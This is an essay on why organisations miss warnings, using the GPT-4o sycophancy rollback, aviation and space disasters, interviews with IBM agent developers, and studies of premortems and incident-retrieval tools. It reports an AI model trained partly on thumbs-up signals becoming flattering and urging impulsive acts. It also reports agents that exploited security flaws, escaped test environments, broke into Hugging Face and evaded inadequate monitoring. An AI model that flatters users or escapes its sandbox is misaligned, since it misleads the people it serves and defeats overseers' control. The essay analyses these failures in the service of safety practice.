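Companies rarely publish enough internal records to show whether a warning reached the people who could act on it. OpenAI was a partial exception in May 2025, when it explained how it had released an excessively flattering, or sycophantic, update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Its staff had been discussing the sycophancy before the release.

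### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem began in training. OpenAI adjusts its models by rewarding responses that do well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For this update it made several changes that each looked like an improvement on its own, including a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the new signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes the update as a whole also weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

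OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written rules for its models discouraged it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But none of this work was part of the pre-launch checks. No launch test measured sycophancy, and the experts who tried the new model in chats were not explicitly told to look for it. Some of them worried more about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off.

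The model did well on prepared test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with other people's. OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' impressions justified holding back an update with good results, and it chose to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

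OpenAI had therefore imagined this failure, but nobody passed on what its researchers knew to the people who designed the launch tests. The testers had only a vague feeling that something was off, and the managers who made the decision discounted it. If someone had told the testers what their colleagues were worried about, they might have been able to identify the problem as sycophancy, and a specific warning would have been harder to dismiss.

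The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault, because OpenAI had relied partly on users' thumbs-up clicks both to train the model and to judge it. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it again in a trial, so the two measurements were likely to miss the same fault, as two reviewers with correlated misses would.

OpenAI wrote its account a week after the release, when it already knew the outcome. It now thinks the testers were "hinting at something important". That may be true, but OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that caused no trouble.

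The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even on the basis of impressions and even when the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI has kept at least the promise about tests. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy score, which had fallen from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new main model (lower is better). It also reported that sycophantic answers in real use had dropped by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Outsiders will find it much harder to check whether testers' doubts can now stop a launch, because companies seldom announce launches they held back for that reason.

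### Warnings that nobody connects

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied official inquiries into accidents and found that most disasters had a long *incubation period*, in which warnings accumulated but nobody connected them. Turner described this in a 1976 article and in the book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978).

One of the original examples was a collision at Hixon in Staffordshire in January 1968. A transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer drove onto an automatic level crossing at about 2 miles an hour. The transporter was 148 feet long, so it needed about 50 seconds just to move its own length, but the crossing gave only 24 seconds' warning of a train. An express hit the transporter, and eleven people died.

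British Railways knew how short the warning was, and the haulage firm knew how slow its vehicles were. A notice by the road told drivers of large or slow vehicles to telephone the signalman, but the crew didn't act on it. After a narrow escape at another crossing in 1966, the firm had written to British Railways and received a dismissive reply. Turner found that organisations often brush aside complaints from outsiders because they assume their own people know more.

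An organisation can miss a serious fault if its teams don't combine their warnings. Suppose a product has a 2% chance of containing such a fault. One team sees a sign that is three times as likely to appear when the fault exists as when it doesn't, which raises the chance to about 6%. Another team sees a different sign that is four times as likely to appear when the fault exists, and puts the chance at about 8%. If the company only investigates chances above 10%, neither sign will trigger an investigation. Someone who knew about both signs would put the chance at about 20%, as long as the signs are independent.

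The GPT-4o release fits Turner's pattern fairly well, since one group at OpenAI knew about the risk and another had noticed a symptom. Turner also described *decoys*, visible problems that draw attention away from the dangerous one. The testers' concern about tone and style may have been a decoy, although a sycophantic model's tone is not really separate from its sycophancy.

Turner started from disasters and looked backward, so every incubation period he studied ended in one. Organisations that never have a disaster must also have plenty of unconnected warnings in their files. Such warnings can therefore help explain an accident, but they aren't enough on their own to predict one.

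### When anomalies become normal

People can also see a warning sign so often that they stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after take-off in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts.

The shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber rings. The engineers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings, but after a flight in 1981 they found it had damaged one. They analysed the damage, concluded that the ring had a good safety margin, and carried on. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers did the same. Each decision was reasonable given the one before it, and each safe return seemed to confirm it. After a few years they were accepting damage that would have alarmed them at the start.

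On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the weather was unusually cold. They had seen worse leakage on an earlier cold flight, but couldn't prove with numbers that cold was the cause. NASA's managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. As at OpenAI in 2025, the people making the decision wanted data and overrode the unease of experienced people.

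Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and believed that the shuttle was safe to fly. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. If Vaughan is right, punishing a few reckless managers would not have prevented the accident.

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation continue.

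This may have been normalisation, with staff coming to see escapes as normal for models under test. But the attack came only about six weeks after the late-May escapes, whereas NASA had more than four years of damaged rings, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's standards slipped step by step. Another explanation is closer to the one Vaughan rejected for NASA. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report on two employees who had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

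If the report is accurate, this warning reached the decision-makers, and they discounted it to protect the schedule. But the published passage doesn't show how serious the employees said the danger was, or whether they predicted that a model would escape. Complaining about weak monitoring is also easier than predicting an escape, since nearly every company could monitor more.

In October, twenty Democratic members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the emails when it answered an earlier letter about the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). At about the same time, OpenAI said that its new monitors, run on a replay of the events of July, raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. This suggests that the two employees had asked for the right thing. But OpenAI built these monitors after the attack and tested them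 on an attack it already understood, so they may do less well on the next one.

### Assuming that the system is safe

A company can have a thorough procedure for finding hazards and still lose warnings if its staff think they already know the answer. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot-air pipe.

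The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the Nimrod with the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led an independent review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. He judged that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

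Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had started, so hindsight may have influenced that last judgment. Other evidence in the Nimrod Review doesn't depend on it. When BAE Systems presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", and it didn't tell its customer these figures. Anyone who counted the entries could have seen the problem two years before the fire.

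The American sociologist Ron Westrum uses the term *requisite imagination* for the ability to picture what could go wrong in enough detail for the system at hand. He thinks this depends on an organisation's culture as well as individual talent, because people need permission to ask awkward questions and someone who will listen to the answers.

In earlier work, Westrum gave the example of how slowly doctors recognised child abuse. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described six infants with bleeding around the brain and broken bones that nobody could explain. Most doctors took no notice until 1962, when a group of paediatricians named the "battered-child syndrome". Westrum argued that paediatricians assumed they would know if parents were injuring their children, and since they didn't know of it, they concluded that it wasn't happening. The engineers who thought the Nimrod was safe anyway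 made much the same inference, and a developer with many users and few complaints might make it too.

### What developers of AI agents notice and act on

These theories come from railways, aircraft and medicine. For AI products, the best evidence comes from interviews in which developers describe the risks they consider and how they choose between them. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different teams at IBM who were building AI agents for customers or employees.

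Before the interview, each developer picked relevant risks from a prepared list. Lee and colleagues chose five of these at random and asked the developer to rank them and explain the ranking. The developers also did a *bow-tie* exercise on one risk that their team had tried to reduce. They wrote the risk in the middle of a diagram, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other, then added controls that prevent the causes or limit the consequences. The researchers used the exercise to study the controls, so it doesn't show whether drawing a bow-tie helps people find new hazards.

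The developers mostly talked about risks close to the product. Nineteen of the 35 raised inaccurate output, and 16 raised actions that nobody could explain or trace. They said much less about wider effects such as lost jobs. When they explained which risks deserved attention, their reasons mostly came down to whether the product would succeed:

| Reason to put a risk first | Developers | Obstacle to reducing a risk | Developers |
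|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the agent's work | 14 | Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Whether people will use the product | 13 | Another team or the company owns the risk | 15 |
| Failures in live use | 12 | Loss of performance | 12 |
| Breaking regulations | 11 | Competing business priorities | 10 |
| Clients' concerns and business goals | 9 | Lack of time | 9 |

One developer had put off addressing the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". OpenAI ran into a similar problem with GPT-4o. Another developer's agent relied on a tool with a security hole. The team that owned the tool knew about the hole but said that fixing it was not a priority.

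Nine developers said they lacked guidance and had to learn by themselves or extrapolate from older kinds of AI. One complained that there were no senior colleagues to ask because so few people had built agents before. The developers could therefore draw on little of the experience that would normally supply some of the warnings on a hazard list.

Business reasons often lead to the right precaution. One developer gave priority to leaks of personal data because clients always ask about them, and 14 of the 35 developers raised leaks of personal or proprietary information, so the researchers' remark that privacy was not a central concern seems a little strong. Developers also tended to rank a risk higher if they didn't know how to control it, so it would be unfair to conclude that they ignored hard problems or cared only about money. Business priorities help least when the people who would be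 harmed are neither clients nor users, as with the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

The study covers only IBM, and the three researchers who classified the interview answers worked there, although they discussed the categories with colleagues from outside the company. The numbers count people who brought up a subject, so the other 26 developers may also have needed more guidance. Lee and colleagues recruited only people who had already worked on reducing risks, and other developers may well pay less attention to risks.

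### The cost of speaking up

Westrum also classified organisations by how they treat people who bring bad news. Some punish them, some tolerate but neglect them, and the best ones train them to speak up and reward them for it. In October 2026 a public dispute began over how OpenAI treats its safety staff.

The company had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigators.

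OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a staff memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns and strongly agreed with the recommendations the three had made.

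OpenAI reportedly suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had helped investigate the attack. The disappearing messages don't show that anyone leaked designs, but they make it harder for either side to prove its case.

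In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they went beyond their jobs in talking to outsiders, and say that OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation. Korbak says that the only reason OpenAI gave, and only verbally, was the way Korbak had communicated with METR. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. Wang replies that the access had been granted for recruiting, that IT had failed to remove it when asked, and that Wang reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

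Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence OpenAI says it has. A company is entitled to protect its designs, even from people with good motives. But the effect on warnings depends less on OpenAI's reasons than on what the remaining staff believe. Korbak and colleagues fear that people who no longer know what is allowed will stop raising concerns.

A simple model suggests which concerns would disappear first. Suppose that an employee speaks up only if

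*p* > *C* / *V*

where *p* is the chance that the concern is justified, *C* is the personal cost of raising it, and *V* is how much the employee values getting a real problem fixed. If *V* is ten times *C*, the employee will mention anything that is more than 10% likely to be real. If the cost goes up fourfold, the threshold rises to 40%. Employees would still report an obvious disaster. They would keep quiet about a model that feels slightly off.

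Nobody has measured whether this has happened at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues have an interest in saying that it has. However, they also describe the earlier culture as open, and 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition for slower AI development that summer. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring are unnamed, so the dismissals don't show how OpenAI treated them.

### Aren't most warnings false alarms?

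Managers can fairly reply that they have to ignore most warnings, because most warnings come to nothing. The classic version of this argument is the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American intelligence had many signs of a Japanese attack in 1941, but they arrived among a much larger number of signs that pointed elsewhere. It was easy to pick out the ones that mattered only afterward.

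Managers have good reason not to act on every warning, because most of those that reach them may be false alarms even when the reviewers are good. Suppose a company receives 1,000 internal warnings a year, 10 of them about serious faults. Its reviewers recognise 9 of the 10, but they also take 10% of the other 990 seriously. They will pass on 108 warnings, of which 99 are false alarms. If the company stopped a launch for each one, it would release very little, and its staff would soon learn to bypass the reviewers.

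But managers can do more with a warning than stop the launch or ignore it. The shift manager at the online shop heard that the refund agent would send store credit to anyone with an order number. Suppose one complaint in 200 reveals a hole that would cost the shop $10,000, so the expected loss per complaint is $50. That is too little to justify delaying the launch for a week, but more than enough to justify spending five minutes typing an order number into the agent to see what happens. The manager could have made that check or asked the builders to.

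A vague warning is often a good reason to look more closely, even though it is a weak reason to cancel something. OpenAI presents its GPT-4o decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it, but it could also have asked the uneasy testers to spend another day on the model, with a list of the faults its researchers were already studying. The employees who complained about monitoring were also asking for a way to look more closely, although monitoring thousands of agents costs more than a day of testing.

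The reply about false alarms also depends on managers knowing how many of their warnings are false. Few can know this unless they record each warning and later check whether it was right. Without such records, a warning they ignored without consequences looks the same as a false one, even if the organisation was just lucky, as NASA was each time a shuttle came home with a damaged O-ring.

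## Do premortems and other prompts to the imagination help?

Managers can set aside an hour to ask staff for their doubts rather than wait to hear them. The best-known way to do this is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein developed for project teams. More recently, researchers have built software that shows AI developers past incidents, or possible harms suggested by a language model. Both approaches are meant to help people imagine more failures, and a premortem may also bring out warnings that people have kept to themselves.

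### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out these steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, everyone works alone and writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the team keeps going round until it has recorded them all.
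5. After the meeting, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

The second step changes the question from what might go wrong to what went wrong. It also makes criticism more welcome, because participants are asked to find flaws. In an ordinary planning meeting, someone who finds one can seem disloyal. McDermott (2023), in a blog post for the research organisation MITRE, recalls attending one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate and feeling pressure to say something insightful. Writing in silence also keeps the first or loudest speaker from choosing the subject for everyone else.

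Klein gives two examples of what the exercise can bring out. One team was making algorithms available to military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention. In the other, an executive noted that a research team would have too little time to prepare a business case before a corporate review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

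In both examples, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. The premortem usefully got that person to share a warning, but the examples don't show that it helps people imagine a failure nobody has thought of. Both examples are also success stories chosen by the method's inventor.

### A premortem for the refund agent

Suppose the online shop holds a premortem two weeks before it launches its refund agent. The leader says that six months have passed and the shop has switched the agent off after losing a lot of money.

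The store-credit problem would be the easiest of the three missing failures to find, because the support worker has already noticed it and only has to write it down. But if the shop invites only the builders, the problem will probably stay hidden.

In a premortem, the builders themselves might recover the false claims about broken articles, which they had removed from their list because one false claim costs about $12. They now have to explain a disaster, and a single $12 loss is too small to do that. Working backward from a large loss, they may ask what could multiply a small one, and think of many people making false claims. If they had only reviewed their old list, they would have started from the $12 again.

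The double refund after a bank dispute is harder to spot, because it takes both the finance staff's knowledge and the builders'. In the third step, everyone writes alone. The failure would come up only if a finance clerk read out something about disputed payments and a builder made the connection. Klein's steps don't include time for combining reasons, although a team could easily add it.

### What the 30% figure means

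Klein says a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that imagining that an event has already occurred makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Other guides have repeated this claim. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), from an association of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, changes it to an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks.

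The study doesn't support either version. Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event that had certainly happened than for one that might happen. But as Collins points out in *The premortem*, they counted the reasons without assessing their quality, so we don't know whether the extra reasons were correct.

The benefit also seems to come from treating the event as certain, not from imagining it in the past. Mitchell and colleagues compared past and future events, and certain and uncertain ones, and concluded that timing by itself mattered little. A leader could therefore probably say "this project is going to fail, so tell me why" and get much the same effect as asking the team to imagine it had already failed.

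More reasons might still mean fewer missed hazards, but a rough calculation suggests that the gain for a team could be modest. Suppose each of six people has a 5% chance of writing down a particular hazard, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

If a premortem makes each person 30% more likely to think of the hazard, the individual chance rises from 5% to 6.5% and the team's chance rises to 33%. If the team instead skips the premortem and invites a seventh person who has an even chance of naming the hazard, the team's chance rises to 63% (1 − 0.95⁶ × 0.5). On these assumptions, who takes part matters much more than how the question is worded. A 30% increase also makes no difference if everyone in the room starts with a zero chance of thinking of the hazard.

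### Do premortems reduce overconfidence?

Most experiments on premortems have measured how confident people feel about a plan. In the best known, from 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose again, most in the premortem group.

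Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were too confident to begin with, and nobody can say how confident they should have been in a hypothetical plan. Their confidence may have risen later because they had improved the plan, or because they felt better once they had an answer to every problem on their own list. A better experiment would use predictions that researchers can check, such as the thesis completion dates predicted in research on the planning fallacy, and test whether a premortem makes them more accurate.

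In *Premortem*, a 2020 poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested 53 students with a more familiar plan, in which a university gives people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Those who imagined failure lost the most confidence, and the effect was fairly large (0.81 standard deviations).

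In a second experiment, with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and people who did it in a group. They take this as a sign that working in a group did no harm. But a study this small would usually detect only a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more, so working in a group could still be noticeably better or worse than working alone.

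The largest study, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), tested 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, pursuing a health goal or solving anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined a result without any hint of whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. However, people who did it tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results.

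These participants were explaining their individual performance, and teams may behave differently. Still, Klein quotes two reasons for failure from a premortem on a billion-dollar sustainability project, and both were outside the team's control. The chief executive retired in one, and a government agency changed its policies in the other.

A hazard list can include outside causes without excusing the team. Teams often forget about thieves, bystanders and banks, for example. The danger is that a team writes "users misused it" and stops there, without asking what its design allowed users to do. X did something similar when it blamed users for the illegal images that Grok had made for them.

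### Do teams make better plans?

*Premortem light* (2016) describes an experiment in which 48 students training to be military officers at Michigan Technological University worked in small teams to complete six unfamiliar challenges on a field course. Each team used a short premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made significantly fewer errors. They took no longer to complete the course overall.

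This is probably the best evidence that a premortem can improve results, because the researchers counted actual errors and compared each team with itself. But a team on an obstacle course can see most of the possible failures and learns within minutes whether its plan works, whereas developers have to think of failures that may be months away and may happen to strangers.

Researchers at the same university also compared the premortem with a more demanding exercise, imagining the worst case. When 72 people reviewed their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. When 82 other people reviewed a complicated plan that was new to them, the premortem produced more reasons. Developers reviewing their own product are more like the first group, so they might do as well with any exercise that makes them concentrate on failure. The two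 methods led to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, which is a reason to try both.

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether premortems find real hazards. As Collins describes the experiment, they recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact, so that it would go off when it got near its target. Some teams had learned to brainstorm and others to run a premortem.

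A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 on both. The scenario came from a historical case, so the panel could also check which teams had named the rare and serious problems that people missed at the time, and the premortem teams did better on this too.

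This is encouraging, though 101 people make only about 20 teams, and a few unusually good ones could have affected the result. The scoring also favoured unusual ideas, so omitted antibiotic doses, which both English hospital teams missed, would have earned few points for creativity. The participants were reviewing somebody else's torpedo and had no reputation or deadline to protect, so the experiment can't show whether a premortem overcomes people's optimism about their own work.

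### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

The most detailed record from actual projects comes from Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. A session took about three hours and produced an average of 32 risks (range 11 to 60). Project teams later reviewed their work stage by stage, using lists of risk topics as prompts, and added what they found to a risk register. The premortems produced 313 (74%) of the 425 risks that reached the registers.

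That figure can easily overstate the premortem's contribution. The premortem came first, so it got credit for every risk that both it and the later review would have found. If the teams had held the reviews first, the reviews might have produced 74% of the register and the premortems the rest. EFCOG says that other methods find only a fraction as many risks in the same time, but gives no figures for them.

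The later reviews still added 112 risks, and about the same proportion of these were serious. EFCOG suggests this was because the teams knew more about their projects by then and because the lists of topics helped them focus. If the teams had stopped after the premortem, they would have missed about a quarter of the risks they eventually recorded.

Many of the risks raised in premortems also seem not to have reached the register. EFCOG examined 19 projects that had reached this stage, and project premortems produced 34 risks on average, which would make about 650 in all. If the 313 risks came from the same 19 projects, only about half of the original risks were registered. Teams probably merged duplicates and dropped trivial entries, but the record doesn't show whether they also dropped anything important.

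Neither this record nor any of the experiments compares a team's predictions with the failures its own project later had. Gallop and colleagues used failures from an old case, and EFCOG compared premortems with later reviews, which can have the same blind spots. Many of the projects in EFCOG's data must have finished since, so somebody could run a better test by counting how many of the problems that actually occurred were on the teams' premortem lists.

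### How premortems go wrong

Timing is a common problem. Klein places the exercise at the beginning of a project, when the team can still change the plan. EFCOG adds that people feel less guilty about naming risks early, because nobody has yet done the work they would be criticising. But participants also need to know enough about the plan to criticise it. If a company holds a premortem after announcing a launch date, its staff may reasonably conclude that it only wants their agreement on record.

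Many teams also invite only their own members. To avoid this, EFCOG recommends adding a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. For the refund agent, the finance clerk and the support worker would be at least as useful, since each knows something the builders don't.

Some organisations have reasons to keep the group small. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about American national security strategy for the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warn that the results of a premortem could leak to the press or Congress. They also worry that participants might use the exercise to weaken a plan, or delay it while trying to remove every risk. They have therefore held premortems in a trusted group and without a written record. This may make people more candid, and a company that fears lawsuits could be tempted to do the same. But warnings that nobody writes down can't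 end up on a hazard list, and members of a trusted group are likely to think alike.

Another weakness is that Klein's last step leaves the project manager to decide what to do with the list. The manager usually has the most to lose from a delay and can discount an item without telling anyone. At Savannah River, the whole team agreed on a response to each risk before leaving the room and wrote it under the risk. The shop could also give each response an owner and a deadline. If the support worker's warning had carried the shift manager's name and a deadline, the shift manager would have found it harder to forget.

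A long list can also reassure people too much. After three hours, a team may have listed 60 risks and a response to each. Given the pruning bias found in the fault-tree experiments, the team will probably overestimate how complete the list is.

Klein has also complained about how Wall Street misuses premortems, in an unpublished paper called *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid* (2019). He wrote it with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, two former investors who became finance professors. The three also discuss where the exercise falls short in *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, an episode of the Capital Allocators podcast.

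They may well be right that many firms run premortems badly. But if people call every unsuccessful premortem a misuse, no result can count against the method. Researchers could avoid this by fixing the procedure in advance and checking that teams follow it before anyone knows how the project turned out.

### Showing developers past incidents and possible harms

People in a premortem can draw only on what they already know. Several research groups have tried to get around this by giving developers material from outside:

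- *AHA!* (2023) describes ways an AI system could misbehave, then collects examples of the resulting harms to different groups of people from crowd workers and a language model.
- *Farsight* (2024) works alongside the tools that people use to write prompts for AI applications. It shows news of related incidents and suggests possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit.
- *BLIP* (2024) extracts and sorts unwanted consequences of digital technology from online articles.
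- *RiskRAG* (2025), from some of the researchers who compared model cards with recorded incidents, drafts the risk section of a model card from similar models' cards and past incidents.
- *RiskLens* (2026) matches a new product with incidents involving other products.

BLIP's makers asked 15 computer science researchers to list the undesirable consequences of technologies. The researchers listed more, and more varied, consequences with BLIP than from memory or by searching online. The sample is small, and people who have just read a catalogue of bad consequences will write down more of them. But searching online also gives people something to read, so BLIP seems to have saved the researchers at least some of the work of finding relevant cases.

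Farsight examined a more useful question, whether people learn anything that lasts after they put the tool away, in a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes. After using the tool, participants were better at identifying the harms of a prompt on their own, and paid more attention to people affected by the application and to less immediate harms. If the improvement lasts, it would answer the usual worry that developers will let software think for them, but a test within one study session can't show whether it does.

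In RiskRAG's main tests, developers preferred its risk sections to ordinary model cards, and the sections helped people choose more carefully between models. This is a low standard to beat, since most model cards have no useful information about risk. The tests also don't show how many hazards the sections miss.

### How RiskLens chooses incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, give enough detail to show how such a tool decides what developers see. A developer describes a product, and the language model GPT-4o classifies it under eight headings, such as the technology, the field of use and the intended users. RiskLens then compares the product with incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies, and gives each incident a score:

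score = σ(Σ *β*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + *β*ₜ*s* + *b*)

Here *m*ᵢ is 1 if the product and the incident fall in the same category under heading *i*, and 0 if they don't. The similarity of the two descriptions is *s*, the *β*s are weights that the system learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a shared technology adds 1.18 to the total before this conversion, and a shared field of use adds 1.06. The developer sees the five incidents with the highest scores, along with hypothetical scenarios, written by a language model, of similar failures in the new product.

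To test the ranking, Tang and colleagues compared the incidents RiskLens chose for 50 products with those chosen by a simpler program that only matches text. GPT-4o judged RiskLens's choice more relevant in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens chose a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler program chose one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge to a user. The phishing case is more useful because criminals could misuse an email marketing tool in the same way.

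But GPT-4o judged the comparisons after supplying the relevance ratings from which RiskLens learned its weights, so RiskLens had learned what its judge considers relevant. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This is some reassurance, although they built the system and so are not ideal judges of it. RiskLens's choice also won 128 of 150 comparisons on products that appeared after the training data ended.

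Tang and colleagues then recruited 21 graduate students and researchers who were familiar with AI. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, spent time with RiskLens and revised the diagram if they wanted to. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the survey, including completeness and rigour. One participant began with bias, misinformation and job displacement, purely from intuition, and later adjusted the scores based on real cases.

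Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the participants judged their own work and that there was no control group. People who spend another hour on a plan usually think they have improved it, whether or not they used software. A stronger study would give a second group the same amount of time with a blank page or a premortem, and have independent experts count the valid hazards on each list without knowing which group wrote it.

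### New hazards or familiar ones?

Development teams are probably often unaware of failures that are well known elsewhere. Incident tools can help by letting developers learn in a few minutes about a failure that hit three other companies. But a tool that only retrieves incidents can't show them a failure that hasn't happened to anyone yet.

RiskLens's scoring also tends to favour familiar incidents. Every match with the product raises an incident's score, so the incidents near the top mostly involve similar technology in a similar business. Developers are most likely to know these incidents already. One participant said that experienced developers would expect the tool "to give something we don't know".

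For the refund agent, a tool of this kind would probably suggest the Air Canada case. The airline's chatbot misinformed a passenger about its refund rules, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. The case is a good match, but "the agent invents a policy" was already fourth on the builders' list.

RiskLens does sometimes suggest more distant cases. For a digital wallet, it suggested an incident at the chatbot company Character AI in which users could see other people's private conversations. After the user study, Tang and colleagues added 13 headings, including one for how a failure happened, which should make it easier to find the same mistake in a different industry.

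Another new heading covers whether a harm stays contained or spreads from person to person. The builders of the refund agent needed this idea to see that thousands of people might copy one $12 trick. But training gave the heading a weight of almost zero (0.006). The weights reflect GPT-4o's ratings, so the low number may only mean that those ratings depended little on how harms spread.

Other methods leave out some hazards by design. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 774 examples of AI applications to build seven charts that help teams notice when a task demands better performance than AI can realistically deliver. For example, a voicemail transcript can contain mistakes and still be useful, but a court transcript can't. The charts could stop a team from starting a hopeless project, but the study deliberately excluded malicious use, where the gap between model cards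 and recorded incidents was largest.

*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) asks people and a language model which harms could follow from five kinds of bias in an AI system, such as unrepresentative training data. This is a sensible way to examine a hiring program, but it would find none of the three failures missing from the refund agent's hazard list, because none of them begins with bias.

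Language models can make up incidents that haven't been recorded. Tantalaki and colleagues cite research in which models suggested harms that even experienced developers might overlook, but warn that models can't replace the lived experience of the people affected. The AHA! paper found that crowd workers and a language model together came up with a wider variety of harms than either did alone, so each apparently misses some harms that the other finds.

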